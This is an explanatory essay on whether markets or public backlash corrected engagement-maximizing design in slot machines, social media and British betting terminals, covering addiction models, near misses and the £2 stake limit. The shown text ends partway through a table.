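# Did markets and public backlash correct engagement-maximizing design in social media and gambling?

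## How a market is supposed to correct a bad design

Engagement-maximizing design is design that a company chooses because it gets users to spend more time or money or to visit more often, whether or not they would endorse that on reflection. The slot machine is an old example. Newer ones are infinite scroll, which keeps loading items in a social media feed so that it has no stopping point; autoplay, which starts the next video automatically; and the loot box, a video game item whose contents depend on chance. Critics have attacked these designs for years, but users have kept choosing them. Some people think this continued use answers the critics, while others think it is the problem. The dispute now extends to AI systems, some of which companies train or sell on how well they please users, but the older products have a longer record.

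### A phone that caught fire

In the textbook account, a market corrects a faulty product when buyers notice the fault and either complain in the hope of a change or stop buying. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. As customers move to rivals, the firm loses money or sees that it soon will, so it fixes the product or withdraws it. The firm can learn what the fault is from complaints, but if customers leave without complaining, it knows only that something is wrong and has to guess what.

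Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 went through most of these steps in about two months. The phone went on sale in the United States in August 2016, at $850 to $890. Some of its batteries overheated and caught fire, and owners complained. Samsung recalled about 2.5 million phones in ten markets, according to IndustryWeek's *Expanded Samsung Note 7 US Recall Ordered* (2016), but replacement phones then caught fire too. Samsung (2016) said it stopped producing, selling and exchanging the phone on October 10. Three days later, a wider American recall covered all 1.9 million phones. Owners could get a refund or another phone, plus a $100 credit if they stayed with Samsung, which looks like a payment to keep them from leaving. Samsung cut its quarterly profit forecast by $2.3 billion, IndustryWeek reported.

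Very few owners had a fire. *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), a notice from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), lists 96 American reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage, or roughly one overheating report for every 20,000 phones. But a burning phone is easy to notice, nobody blames the owner, and every other owner has reason to fear the same will happen to them.

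Even so, the Note 7 recall is not a clear example of market correction, meaning a change in a product that customers cause by leaving, buying less or moving to a rival. The CPSC approved the refund program. The agency usually negotiates recalls with companies instead of going to court to compel them (PropertyCasualty360, 2016), but court action remains possible, and federal law forbids anyone to sell a product under such a recall. Complaints, the regulator and the fear of lost sales all pushed toward a recall, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

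### Where the steps fail

The harm from a slot machine or a social media feed comes late and in small pieces, such as a lost evening or a debt that builds over a year. Buyers can respond to delayed harm once they know of it. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) cites an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was down by 34 percent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. That is a large response, but it followed a government report on a product that companies had been selling for decades.

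The harm may also fall on a minority. Becker and Murphy point out that gambling is addictive to some people and not to others, and they expect consumption of strongly addictive goods to split into two clusters, one near zero and one at a high level. The Note 7 fires also hit a minority, but any owner could have been next. A casual gambler has little reason to think he will lose as much as a neighbor did, so he neither leaves nor complains.

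Suppose a game has 100 customers, of whom 90 spend £2 a month and ten spend £100. The ten supply £1,000 of the £1,180 in monthly revenue, about 85 percent. If a fifth of the light spenders quit in disgust at the design, the company loses £36 a month. If it removes the feature that keeps the ten playing, it risks most of its revenue. So the company loses little revenue when people the design does not hurt leave, and the people it does hurt find it hardest to leave.

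Heavy users may not complain either, because many of them blame themselves. The best figures are for smoking. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), by Gruber and Köszegi, cites earlier work in which eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 38 million of 46 million had tried. The average smoker tried about once every eight and a half months, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Smokers bet with friends that they would stop, or announced it so that a relapse would embarrass them. In one study, they tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. None of these efforts reached the manufacturer as a complaint about the cigarette, because smokers were trying to change their own habit.

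If all of a person's friends use one app, quitting it alone also means giving up their company, so the person may stay while wishing that nobody used it.

Gruber and Köszegi doubt that a rival would step in and sell restraint. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, they write, a second firm would have a reason to sell a drug that removed the pain for customers who wanted to smoke for a night. The same person could buy both at different times. They guess that the market probably undercuts its own self-control products. This is only a guess, but it identifies a weakness in relying on rivals to correct a bad design, because competition serves whatever the customer wants at the moment of paying.

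### Two readings of repeated choice

All of these failures assume that something is wrong with the product, but people's behavior can also be read as evidence that nothing is. Economists usually work with revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices reflect what they want. Under this assumption, someone who opens the same video app every evening, when she has other things to do, wants to spend her evenings that way. If so, the market leaves the design alone because it has no defect from the customers' point of view.

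Becker and Murphy extended this reading to addiction. In their model, a person's enjoyment at any moment depends on ordinary goods, on consumption *c* of the addictive good, and on a stock *S* built up by past consumption. In the simplest version, each use adds to the stock, which decays at the rate δ, so it changes at the rate *c* − δ*S*. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers well-being but can increase the desire for the next dose. The person knows this, so she adds the money value of the later damage to the market price to get a "full price," and consumes only when the good is worth that much to her. She is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. A man is a rational addict in this sense if he takes up slot machines knowing that he will crave them and judges the pleasure worth the craving.

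Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction implies that strong addictions end abruptly, because present and future use reinforce each other so strongly that quitting gradually is not the best plan. The model also allows for unhappy addicts. Becker and Murphy argue that people often turn to an addictive good because of a divorce or a lost job, and would be even unhappier without it. They compare smokers who claim that they want to quit but can't with single people who claim that they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. The model's weakness is that its definition of "rational" rules out very little. Even a person who ignores the future altogether satisfies it, and Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether to call such a person rational.

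The rival reading starts from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the job off until April 15.

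A single number, β, is enough to produce the reversal. Suppose a person counts the present in full and multiplies everything later by β, say 0.8. In February both dates lie in the future, so she compares 0.8 × 7 with 0.8 × 8 and chooses seven. On April 1 she compares 7 with 0.8 × 8, which is 6.4, and waits. With pleasures she makes the opposite error. At noon she decides against an extra episode that would bring 5 in pleasure tonight and 6 in tiredness tomorrow, but at midnight she watches it because the 6 now counts as only 4.8.

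O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that comparing a person's two selves is "in principle problematic," since the person disagrees with herself. In most situations they side with the long-run view, which is how a fully informed person would now want herself to behave in the future. This is her reflective preference, as opposed to the one revealed by her choices. They also distinguish naive people, who expect to behave better tomorrow, from sophisticated people, who know that they won't. Sophistication can make matters worse when the reward is immediate, because a person who is sure she will give in tomorrow sees less point in holding out today.

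Gruber and Köszegi compared the two readings. Using smoking data from American birth records for 1989 to 1996, they looked at the months between the passing of a state cigarette tax and the day it took effect. Smoking fell before the price rose, which fits Becker and Murphy and is evidence against the view that smokers never look ahead. But people can look ahead and still fail to keep to their plans. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations did not predict who would quit. Five years later, 74 percent of those who had expected not to be smoking still were, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to be.

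Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that their data could not statistically separate the two models, because present-biased smokers also cut down ahead of a price rise. But the models support different taxes. If smokers are rational addicts, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others, whereas if they are present-biased, it should also cover "internalities," the harm they do to their own later selves. Gruber and Köszegi estimate this harm at around $30 a pack, a hundred times the estimated harm to others.

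### What habit does to the numbers

Habit creates a similar gap. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model of online feeds around the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without quite deciding to, and a host who sees the empty bowl and refills it. The user in the model has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. Each item has some probability of triggering the impulsive side, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next item. Otherwise, the deliberate side decides whether to stay. The deliberate side also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account what the impulsive side will do there.

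In an invented example, a user gets real value from ten items on average and gains half a point on each, after allowing for what else she could be doing. She loses a full point on every item beyond those. In the basic model, the average number of extra items is *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is zero, she sees ten items on average and comes out 5 points ahead. When it is 0.8, she sees fourteen and comes out 1 point ahead. At 0.85, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops opening the app.

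In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users do quit, but late and all at once. Until then, an operator who watches only session length sees steady improvement. The paper notes that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. The model assumes an operator who cares only about users' welfare, so even an operator who isn't greedy can mistake longer sessions for happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that for some content, a longer session can mean a happier user.

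Usage figures alone can't show whether people are present-biased or following a consistent plan, because both readings predict heavy use and sudden quitting. Better evidence comes from what people do when they can bind themselves in advance. Someone with consistent preferences has no use for a device that only removes an option, which is why O'Donoghue and Rabin call such devices "smoking guns" for present bias. Weak demand for limits proves little, however, because people who are naive about their present bias never ask for them. For smoking, the broken forecasts and the torn dollar bills favor present bias over a consistent plan, but feeds and slot machines require separate evidence.

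### Five questions for each case

1. Did the default change, or did the company only add an option? A user who is sure of stopping early tomorrow has no reason to switch on a limit tonight.
2. Did the change cover everyone or only minors? There is some support for starting with the young: Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger smokers, and less educated ones, behaved much more myopically than others. But most of the smokers who tried to quit and failed were adults.
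3. Did the time or money that users lost go down? A company can drop a notorious feature and take in just as much as before.
4. Did a substitute appear? Displacement is the movement of use or spending from a restricted product to another one, and it can cancel a fall that looks impressive in the figures for the first product.
5. Which force caused the change: exit, outrage, rivals, courts or regulation? Exit and rivals make a market correction. Outrage is backlash, public pressure through the press, whistleblowers, campaigns or organized customers, without legal force. A change that a law, a regulator or a court requires is a mandated change. Several forces often act at once, as they did on Samsung, and then the order of events is usually the best clue to which one mattered.

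## Slot machines: the design and what exposure did to it

The slot machine makes a good first case because researchers have tested many of its parts separately.

### How the machine works

On a modern slot machine, the spinning reels only display the result. A random number generator runs through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly 1,000 a second. When the player bets, the machine takes the generator's current value and shows the corresponding reel positions (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*). Practice doesn't improve the player's chances, and an hour without a payout doesn't make one more likely.

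Some reel positions can be made more likely than others. Suppose a reel has 20 stops, with the jackpot symbol on one of them. On an ordinary reel, that symbol lands on the payline, where it counts, once in 20 spins, and just above or below it twice in 20. A designer can instead use a "virtual reel," a list of 60 entries, and give one entry to the jackpot symbol and six to each of its two neighbors. The symbol now lands on the payline once in 60 spins and just above or below it 12 times in 60. The player sees the same reel, but the jackpot symbol lands on the payline a third as often and narrowly misses it twice as often.

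Those numbers are invented, but real slot machines use this method. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) describes virtual reels as a common source of near misses. It also cites work by Harrigan and Dixon, who studied manufacturers' design documents and found that machines can produce near misses far more often than chance would.

Newer machines also let the player bet on many lines at once. A player who puts 10 cents on each of nine lines stakes 90 cents. If one line pays 40 cents, she has lost 50 cents, but the machine animates the winning symbols and plays a jingle. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013) give this example of a "loss disguised as a win" in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that players tend to bet on as many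 lines as they can, and that when they do, they get more of these disguised losses than real wins.

At five seconds a spin, a slot machine player can make 12 bets a minute, more than the number of draws a twice-weekly lottery holds in a month.

### Why a losing streak doesn't stop people

Slot machines use variable-ratio reinforcement, in which the number of actions needed to get a reward varies unpredictably around an average. A rat that gets food on every tenth lever press can soon tell when the food has stopped. But if the food comes every tenth press only on average, long gaps are normal, and the rat has little reason to give up during one.

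*The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* (Leino, Torsheim and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for Jokerdryss Bling Bling, a game of pure chance on Norway's state-run Multix machines. In January 2010, about one in every 7.7 bets paid something. If every bet has the same chance, 20 bets in a row will all pay nothing about 6 percent of the time. At the game's usual pace, 20 bets take a minute and a half, so a regular player often has losing streaks this long and learns nothing from them.

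The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses help to fill these gaps. He wrote that almost hitting the jackpot makes another bet more likely and "costs the owner of the device nothing."

### What an hour of play costs

The average cost of playing depends on three numbers:

expected loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × house edge

The average bet on Jokerdryss Bling Bling was 6.67 kroner, and a spin took 4.5 seconds, which allows 800 spins an hour. The game paid back 91.86 percent of stakes, so the house edge, the average share the operator keeps, was 8.14 percent. The expected loss was therefore 6.67 × 800 × 0.0814, or about 434 kroner an hour (roughly $76 at the time). Norway capped each player's losses on these machines at 400 kroner a day, less than the expected loss from one hour of play.

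The 8 percent edge applies to every stake, not just to the money the player brought. In an hour she stakes more than 5,300 kroner, mostly by betting her winnings again. Australian machines can cost players much more. *Facing up to Problem Gambling* quotes the journalist Drew Rooke, who put the cost at $600 to $1,200 an hour at the maximum bet and speed.

Under the formula, halving the stake or the speed of play halves the loss, unless players compensate by playing longer or betting more.

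### Near misses and disguised losses in the laboratory

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues had 40 volunteers play a simple machine with two reels of six symbols for 50 pence a win. The volunteer chose which symbol had to line up on some spins, and the computer chose on the others. One spin in six won, two in six were near misses that stopped one place away, and the rest missed by more. After a near miss on a symbol they had picked themselves, volunteers were less pleased than after a clear miss but more eager to keep playing. Near misses did not make them more eager when the computer had picked the symbol. In brain scans of another 15 volunteers, near misses raised activity in two regions that also responded to wins, the ventral striatum and the anterior insula.

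Clark and colleagues asked people how much they wanted to continue, but did not measure how long they played. The evidence that near misses prolong play is much weaker. In one of the most cited experiments, three groups saw near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. The researchers then removed all wins and near misses and counted how many more times people played. The 30 percent group lasted longest, at about ten spins, compared with six or seven for the others, but individuals varied enormously. Pisklak and colleagues found that attempts to repeat such results had mostly failed, and they found no effect in their own tests on pigeons and people. In 2026, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still cited the 30 percent result as a finding. Near misses probably make people want another spin, but it is unclear whether they add much to what people lose in a night.

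The case against disguised losses is stronger, because they give players a false idea of how they are doing. Dixon and colleagues had 96 gamblers, most of whom they met at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue, play 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set had 144 ordinary losses, 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses, so the simulator presented 56 spins as wins although the player came out ahead on only 28. With the sound on, players significantly overestimated how often they had won more than they bet. Most also preferred playing with sound.

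Manufacturers could easily weaken the disguise by changing the sound, without changing the odds. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sound on disguised losses with a negative one. Players then reacted to these spins more as they did to ordinary losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin.

### Slower spins and smaller bets

The best evidence on speed and stakes comes from a study of real machines, reviewed in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017). Sharpe and colleagues modified eight machines in venues in New South Wales and observed 779 gamblers. On machines with a maximum bet of $1, people played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less money. They also drank and smoked less. Slowing the game from 3.5 to 5 seconds a spin had little effect on any of these.

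The slower game should have cut losses by 30 percent for someone playing at full speed, but perhaps few people were playing that fast. Harris and Griffiths suggest that gamblers may have played more slowly because they knew researchers were watching. Only a fifth of those tested had gambling problems, too few to show whether slower spins would help people with gambling problems in particular.

Some evidence suggests that slower games may reduce gambling. In a Danish laboratory, Linnet and colleagues gave 15 pathological gamblers and 15 other people a slot machine that ran at two or three seconds a spin. At two seconds, 60 percent of the pathological gamblers kept playing until the researchers stopped them, compared with 7 percent of the others. At three seconds, the figures were 40 and 20 percent. But in a group of 15, the difference between 60 and 40 percent is three people. In a much larger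 experiment with 1,002 experienced online gamblers, slowing a roulette game reduced the money they bet even though they spent more time playing, according to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*.

The Norwegian data complicate the case for lower stakes. Leino and colleagues analyzed the play of all 31,109 people who used Multix machines in January 2010, and found that games with a narrower range of stakes, which usually meant a lower maximum, attracted more bets. Ballpower players, who could stake at most 5 kroner per bet, made an average of 1,253 bets that month, while blackjack players, who could stake up to 50 kroner, averaged 39.

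That is weak evidence that a cap on bets could backfire, because with only eight games to compare, the effect of the maximum bet is hard to separate from the games' other differences. Ballpower, for example, is a game of chance with a jackpot of 1,500 kroner, while blackjack is a card game with a top prize of 125. Sharpe and colleagues changed the limit on the machines themselves, so their result is the better guide to what a cap does during a session. Players might still come back more often to make up for it, but the study observed only single sessions and could not have shown this.

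### Who loses the money

A small group of gamblers supplies a large share of the money. *Gambling consumption and harm* reviews a study by Grönroos and colleagues in which people with gambling problems made up 2.8 percent of the sample but accounted for 18.8 percent of spending. On average, they spent about eight times as much as everyone else. The 4.2 percent of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending. These figures cover all gambling, not just slot machines.

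By the study's measure, 71 percent of the biggest spenders did not have a gambling problem. An operator can therefore want these features without setting out to exploit addicts, because anything that keeps heavy spenders playing brings in money. But some of those heavy spenders will have gambling problems. If the operator redesigned its games so that people with gambling problems stopped losing money, it could lose nearly a fifth of its revenue.

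The industry replies that most players have no gambling problem and enjoy the features, and there is evidence for both claims. Harris and Griffiths (2016), in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, cite estimates that 0.5 percent of British adults had a gambling problem and another 4.2 percent were at risk. The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body, reported that 61 percent of American casino visitors said machines were their favorite game. Players with and without gambling problems also tend to find faster games more exciting.

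But the 0.5 percent is a share of all adults, including those who never play slot machines. The machines also cause far more trouble than other games. They were the main problem game for 69 percent of gamblers on Finland's national gambling helpline, according to *Gambling expenditure by game type among weekly gamblers in Finland*.

Players' enjoyment is real, but they may like the jingles partly because they mistakenly think they are winning. If so, their choice of machine is weak evidence that they would still choose it if they knew how often they actually won. Some restrictions also barely reduce enjoyment. In a field experiment in Sydney with more than 400 gamblers, Blaszczynski and colleagues found that limiting the maximum bet had no significant effect on satisfaction or enjoyment, for people with or without gambling problems. Slower reels slightly reduced satisfaction, but about as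 many people intended to keep playing as at normal speed.

### What exposure achieved

In 2012, Natasha Dow Schüll published *Addiction by Design*, a book on machine gambling in Las Vegas. Industry representatives told her the aim was to maximize revenue per available customer and encourage "playing to extinction," which means playing until the customer has no money left. *'Playing to extinction'* (Rintoul, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the phrase. Journalists such as Rooke also wrote about the machines. The idea behind the near miss had been in print since 1953.

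There is little sign that any of this led manufacturers to change the design voluntarily. Eight years after Schüll's book, Scarfe and colleagues were still describing machines that played celebratory effects on losses, and in 2025 Rintoul and colleagues wrote that many gambling products had become more intense over time. A company may have toned down a game without researchers noticing, but if so, that did not change the standard machine.

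The clearest changes came from governments. Queensland banned the intentional design of near misses. Britain cut the maximum stake on its betting-shop machines to £2 and banned several features of online slots. Norway removed its privately run slot machines.

In Australia, exposure led to a political fight, which the clubs that run slot machines won. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended in 2010 that all machines use a system that lets players set limits on their losses. The federal government tried to make this law. ClubsNSW, which represents the clubs in New South Wales, campaigned against politicians in marginal seats and blocked the reform. Fifteen years later, no Australian government had introduced the system across a whole state. Some casinos now have to use it, largely because inquiries found widespread money laundering.

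The clubs had a lot of money to lose. Bankstown Sports Club, the largest in New South Wales, took A$105 million from its 725 machines in the 2024 financial year, or about A$145,000 a machine. Gambling brought in 70 percent of its earnings.

### Fewer machines in Italy and Finland

Italy and Finland reduced the number of machines and left their design mostly unchanged. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* (Marionneau, Mandolesi and colleagues, 2022) compared the results using gross gambling revenue, which is customers' total net losses.

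Italy's national and regional governments agreed in 2017 to remove about a third of the country's basic machines, most of them outside casinos. Between 2016 and 2019, the number of these machines fell by 35 percent, but gamblers' losses on them fell by only 13 percent, so the average remaining machine took in about a third more than before. Marionneau and colleagues think operators had probably removed the least profitable ones. The cuts did not apply to video lottery terminals, a more addictive kind of machine found in arcades. The number of terminals grew by 7 percent and losses on them by 2 percent. Total machine losses fell by 6 percent.

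In 2019, Italy also made the remaining machines more expensive to play by cutting the share of stakes that the basic machines paid back from 70 to 68 percent. Players then lost an average of 32 cents per euro staked instead of 30, an increase of about 7 percent. The state's revenue from these machines rose even though there were far fewer of them. In the Piedmont region, where authorities removed half the machines and restricted opening hours, gambling fell sharply.

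In Finland, the pressure came from the public. People who had experienced gambling harm launched a petition in March 2019 to take machines out of public spaces, a minister took up the idea, and 60 percent of Finns polled wanted the machines in separate arcades. That September, the monopoly operator, Veikkaus, said it would remove some machines. It eventually planned to remove 8,000 of the 18,500 machines outside casinos and arcades.

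Veikkaus had removed only 5 percent of these machines by the end of February 2020, and the pandemic closures then made further measurement impossible. Losses fell during those two months, but they had already been falling. A representative of the shops and restaurants that hosted the machines predicted that hosts would give up the two least profitable machines out of five and get one better machine in return. One Veikkaus representative said the machines were in use only about 30 percent of the time. If so, most players could probably have found a free one even after the full cut.

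## Fixed-odds betting terminals in Great Britain and the £2 stake

Unlike Italy and Finland, which removed machines, Britain kept them in its betting shops and cut the maximum stake on roulette, their main game, from £100 to £2.

### How roulette got into betting shops

A fixed-odds betting terminal (FOBT) is a touch-screen machine that offers roulette and similar games. British bookmakers installed the first ones in 1999, according to the timeline in Racing Post's *FOBTs*. An article in The Conversation explains that a tax change in 2001 let bookmakers take bets on a digital roulette wheel as they would on a horse race. Even with broadcasts from around the world, a shop had a new race only every few minutes, while the wheel spun every 20 seconds. Customers could stake up to £100 on each spin. The limit on the next most popular gambling machines was £2, according to *Betting machine stakes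 cut to £2* (2018), a comment from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

Some bookmakers had expected the machines to earn little and were surprised when they earned more than bets placed over the counter. Betting shops had been struggling to replace the older customers who bet on horses and dogs, and roulette on the machines kept the shops in business.

The Gaming Board, then the regulator, went to court with the Association of British Bookmakers over whether the machines were legal, and the two sides settled in November 2003. They agreed on a code that allowed four machines per shop, a top stake of £100 and a top prize of £500. Tessa Jowell, the culture secretary, said the machines were "on probation." By the time the Gambling Act of 2005 gave them a legal category, B2, shops had about 20,000 of them. The Campaign for Fairer Gambling later complained that the government had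 never explained how the probation would work.

### Press, campaigners and customers

Derek Webb, a gambling expert, founded and funded that campaign, which launched "Stop the FOBTs" in early 2013, according to a sponsored post by its spokesman in LabourList (2020). The campaign wanted a maximum stake of £2. Newspapers began calling the machines the "crack cocaine" of gambling.

Customers kept playing during the campaign. In the first quarter of 2015, two years after it began, they staked £10.6 billion on B2 games, 4 percent more than a year earlier. Much of that was winnings they bet again, and they lost roughly £300 million. Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, reasonably complained that the media confused stakes with losses.

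The bookmakers responded with a voluntary code in September 2013. It let players set their own limits on time and money and introduced on-screen warnings, which from March 2014 appeared after every £250 or 30 minutes. From January 2015, players had to choose whether to set a limit. Bookmakers also used a fifth of their shop windows for messages about responsible gambling. The code did not change the £100 stake or the 20-second spin.

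### The £50 rule

The government's first restriction on high stakes took effect on April 6, 2015. To bet more than £50 a spin, players had to log in to an account, which required an email address or phone number, or pay staff at the counter. Account statements and talking to staff were meant to help players stay in control.

Most players found a simpler answer, which was to bet just under £50. DCMS's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016), by the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, drew on data from the two companies that supplied nearly all the machines. The amounts staked on B2 games in roughly the first six months, compared with the same months a year earlier, were:

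| Size of stake | April–September 2014 | April–September 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £40 | £10.87bn | £11.39bn | +£0.52bn |
| £40–£50 | £1.39bn | £5.77bn | +£4.38bn |
| Over £50 | £7.96bn | £2.60bn | −£5.36bn |
| Total | £20.22bn | £19.76bn | −£0.45bn |

(The evaluation's text puts the two large shifts at £5.1 billion and £6.2 billion, but its quarterly figures add up to the smaller amounts in the table.)

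Stakes above £50 fell by two-thirds, but an increase in the £40–£50 range offset about four-fifths of that fall. Total stakes fell by only 2 percent. Sessions that included a B2 game became about 6 percent longer, rising from 9.65 to 10.23 minutes, while the average time between roulette spins stayed at about 37 seconds. Many people seem to have taken longer to bet the same amount of money.

DCMS suggested that players might have been avoiding the check to stay anonymous, or that the check might have made them stop and think. The clustering just below the threshold fits the first explanation better, and counter staff authorized higher stakes in only about 1 percent of sessions. DCMS estimated that the industry would take £66 million to £78 million less over a year than it otherwise would have. But a rise in the tax on the machines had taken effect a month before the rule, so even that modest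 fall may not be entirely due to the rule.

Two-thirds of the money staked above £50 moved out of that range when the only obstacle was a login or a trip to the counter. Many players apparently valued the higher stake less than their privacy or a minute's convenience. This weakens the argument bookmakers could make that people who staked £100 wanted to stake that much.

### The argument over a lower limit

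Opponents of a bigger cut said that the machines were an ordinary legal product and that the evidence of harm was thin. Snowdon (2016), in *Fixed-odds betting terminals*, pointed out that the machines accounted for 13.6 percent of British gambling spending, less than half the share of either lotteries or online gambling. He found no evidence that problem gambling had risen since 1999, and Britain had fewer betting shops than at any time since 2003. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, *Fixed Odds Betting Terminals Debate*, 2016), the Conservative MP David Nuttall said the evidence did not support claims that people became addicted. Another speaker reminded ministers that horse racing depended on their decision.

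The bookmakers' most concrete warning was about jobs. The Bennett Institute's *More troubles for the High Street* (2019) noted that the machines brought in half the profits of some shops. The shops were most concentrated in poorer towns, which had little to replace them.

As with slot machines, the rate of problem gambling among all adults is a poor guide to the rate among players. DCMS cited a survey estimate that 7.2 percent of people who used machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, compared with about 0.6 percent of all adults. The rate for online slots, casino games and bingo was nearly as high, at 6.3 percent. Neither figure shows what caused the problem, since people who already gamble too much may seek out fast games. But Heather Wardle, a gambling researcher at LSHTM, said problem gamblers were more likely than others to bet often at the highest stakes. If so, a lower maximum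 stake would affect them most, whatever caused their problem gambling.

A supporter of cutting the stake, writing in The Conversation, called the demand for proof of causation a "gigantic red herring." The gambling industry funded research and could control access to the data, so it was well placed to complain that evidence was lacking. The writer believed that waiting for evidence had delayed the cut by five years.

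### The decision and the fight over its date

In March 2016, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones brought a bill on the machines to the House of Lords. He recalled that Jowell had left the £100 stake open to change if evidence of harm emerged, according to Hansard's *Gambling (Categorisation and Use of B2 Gaming Machines) Bill [HL]* (2016). The government opened a review that October. Labour and the Liberal Democrats promised a £2 limit in their 2017 election manifestos. In October 2017, Breon Corcoran, the departing chief executive of Paddy Power Betfair, disagreed with other bookmakers and called for a limit of £10 or less.

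Arcades and casinos also spent large sums lobbying MPs for the cut, according to The Independent's *Major flaws revealed in government’s attempt to tackle ‘crack cocaine’ gambling machines*. They stood to gain, since the government's own assessment suggested that £440 million in business would move from bookmakers to other parts of the industry. These rivals asked Parliament to restrict a competitor rather than winning its customers with a less harmful product, as they would have in a market correction. Their own slot machines had many of the same features as the bookmakers' terminals.

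The government announced the £2 limit on May 17, 2018. The BBC later reported that the regulator, the Gambling Commission, had recommended £2 that March, while The Conversation said it had not.

By July, newspapers were reporting that the cut might be delayed, according to *Gambling* (2018) by the law firm John Gaunt. Customers were losing about £97 million a month on B2 games, so even a short delay was worth a lot to the bookmakers. Tracey Crouch, the sports minister, resigned in November over the delay. The limit took effect on April 1, 2019.

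### What the limit did to an hour of play

A roulette wheel with 37 numbers pays out as if it had 36, so the house keeps one part in 37, or 2.7 percent of stakes on average. A spin every 20 seconds makes 180 spins an hour. The expected loss for someone who played at that pace was:

- at £100 a spin: 100 × 180 × 0.027 = £486 an hour
- at £2 a spin: 2 × 180 × 0.027 = £9.72 an hour

Few people played that fast. At the average of 37 seconds a spin, the figures are about £260 and £5.

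Players can also lose far more than the average in a bad hour. Someone who bets £100 on red 180 times an hour will lose more than about £1,800 in roughly one hour out of six. The Gambling Commission had told ministers that a player could quite possibly lose several thousand pounds in an hour. At £2 a spin, the £1,800 loss would be about £36.

But the rule covered only one kind of game on the machine. The same terminals also ran slot games in legal category B3, which already had a £2 limit. The Independent reported that players could bet on these eight times as fast, or about once every 2.5 seconds, and DCMS put the average house edge on slots at about 8 percent. At full speed, a player staking £2 would lose an average of 2 × 1,440 × 0.08, or about £230 an hour. A player who switched to slots on the same machine could therefore still lose almost as much as a £50 roulette player had before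 the cut, which was about £243 an hour. The Gambling Commission said it had warned the government that low-stakes slots were as harmful as high-stakes roulette.

### Virtual Cycling and Pick 'n' 36

Two bookmakers launched roulette-style games as the limit took effect. The games took bets over the counter, which the limit on machines did not cover.

Betfred's game was a virtual cycling race, shown on a screen in the shop. Two cyclists rode around a track marked with the numbers 1 to 36, and the winning number was the one where the rider behind caught the rider in front. Customers could also bet on odd or even numbers, colors, rows and columns, as in roulette. The maximum stake was £500, five times the old limit on the machines. Paddy Power's game, Pick 'n' 36, also used the numbers 1 to 36 and had a maximum stake of £100, the same as the old limit.

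Neil McArthur, the Gambling Commission's chief executive, had written to bookmakers the weekend before to warn them against getting around the cut. On Tuesday, April 2, the regulator announced that both companies had withdrawn their games after a further warning. The Gambling Commission's *Following a warning from the regulator two major high street bookmakers* (2019) said that the companies might still face action and that the regulator might also investigate the senior staff responsible. The regulator had also warned a third company that was about to launch a similar product. Racing Post's *Bookmakers threatened with action after new games 'undermine' FOBT stake cut* reported that this company was understood to be William Hill.

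Betfred argued that these were not machine games, because customers had to fill in a slip and hand it to a member of staff, who could talk to them. This argument has some merit, since a paper slip is slower than a touch screen and the £50 rule had tried to encourage contact with staff. The game's £500 maximum is harder to explain. Betfred also said that the new limit would make many of its shops unviable and that it was trying to build up its counter business.

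Paddy Power said its game had been a short trial in a few shops. It told the Racing Post that it would assess how customers had responded, but a spokesman said in the BBC's *Bookmakers pull new games after Gambling Commission warning* that the game would not go into shops across the chain. The company's former chief executive had called for a stake limit of £10 or less.

Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, called the games "FOBTs through the back door," and Crouch condemned any attempt to get around the limit. Betfred said it had removed its game after talking to the Gambling Commission, though the public criticism may have added to the pressure. The regulator got both games withdrawn within about a day by insisting on the "spirit and intention" of the rule.

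### Where the money went

The cut nearly eliminated B2 play. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (November 2020) covers the first full year after the cut, and the earlier year's figures are calculated from the changes it reports. The money figures are gross gambling yield, the amount customers lost.

| | April 2018–March 2019 | April 2019–March 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
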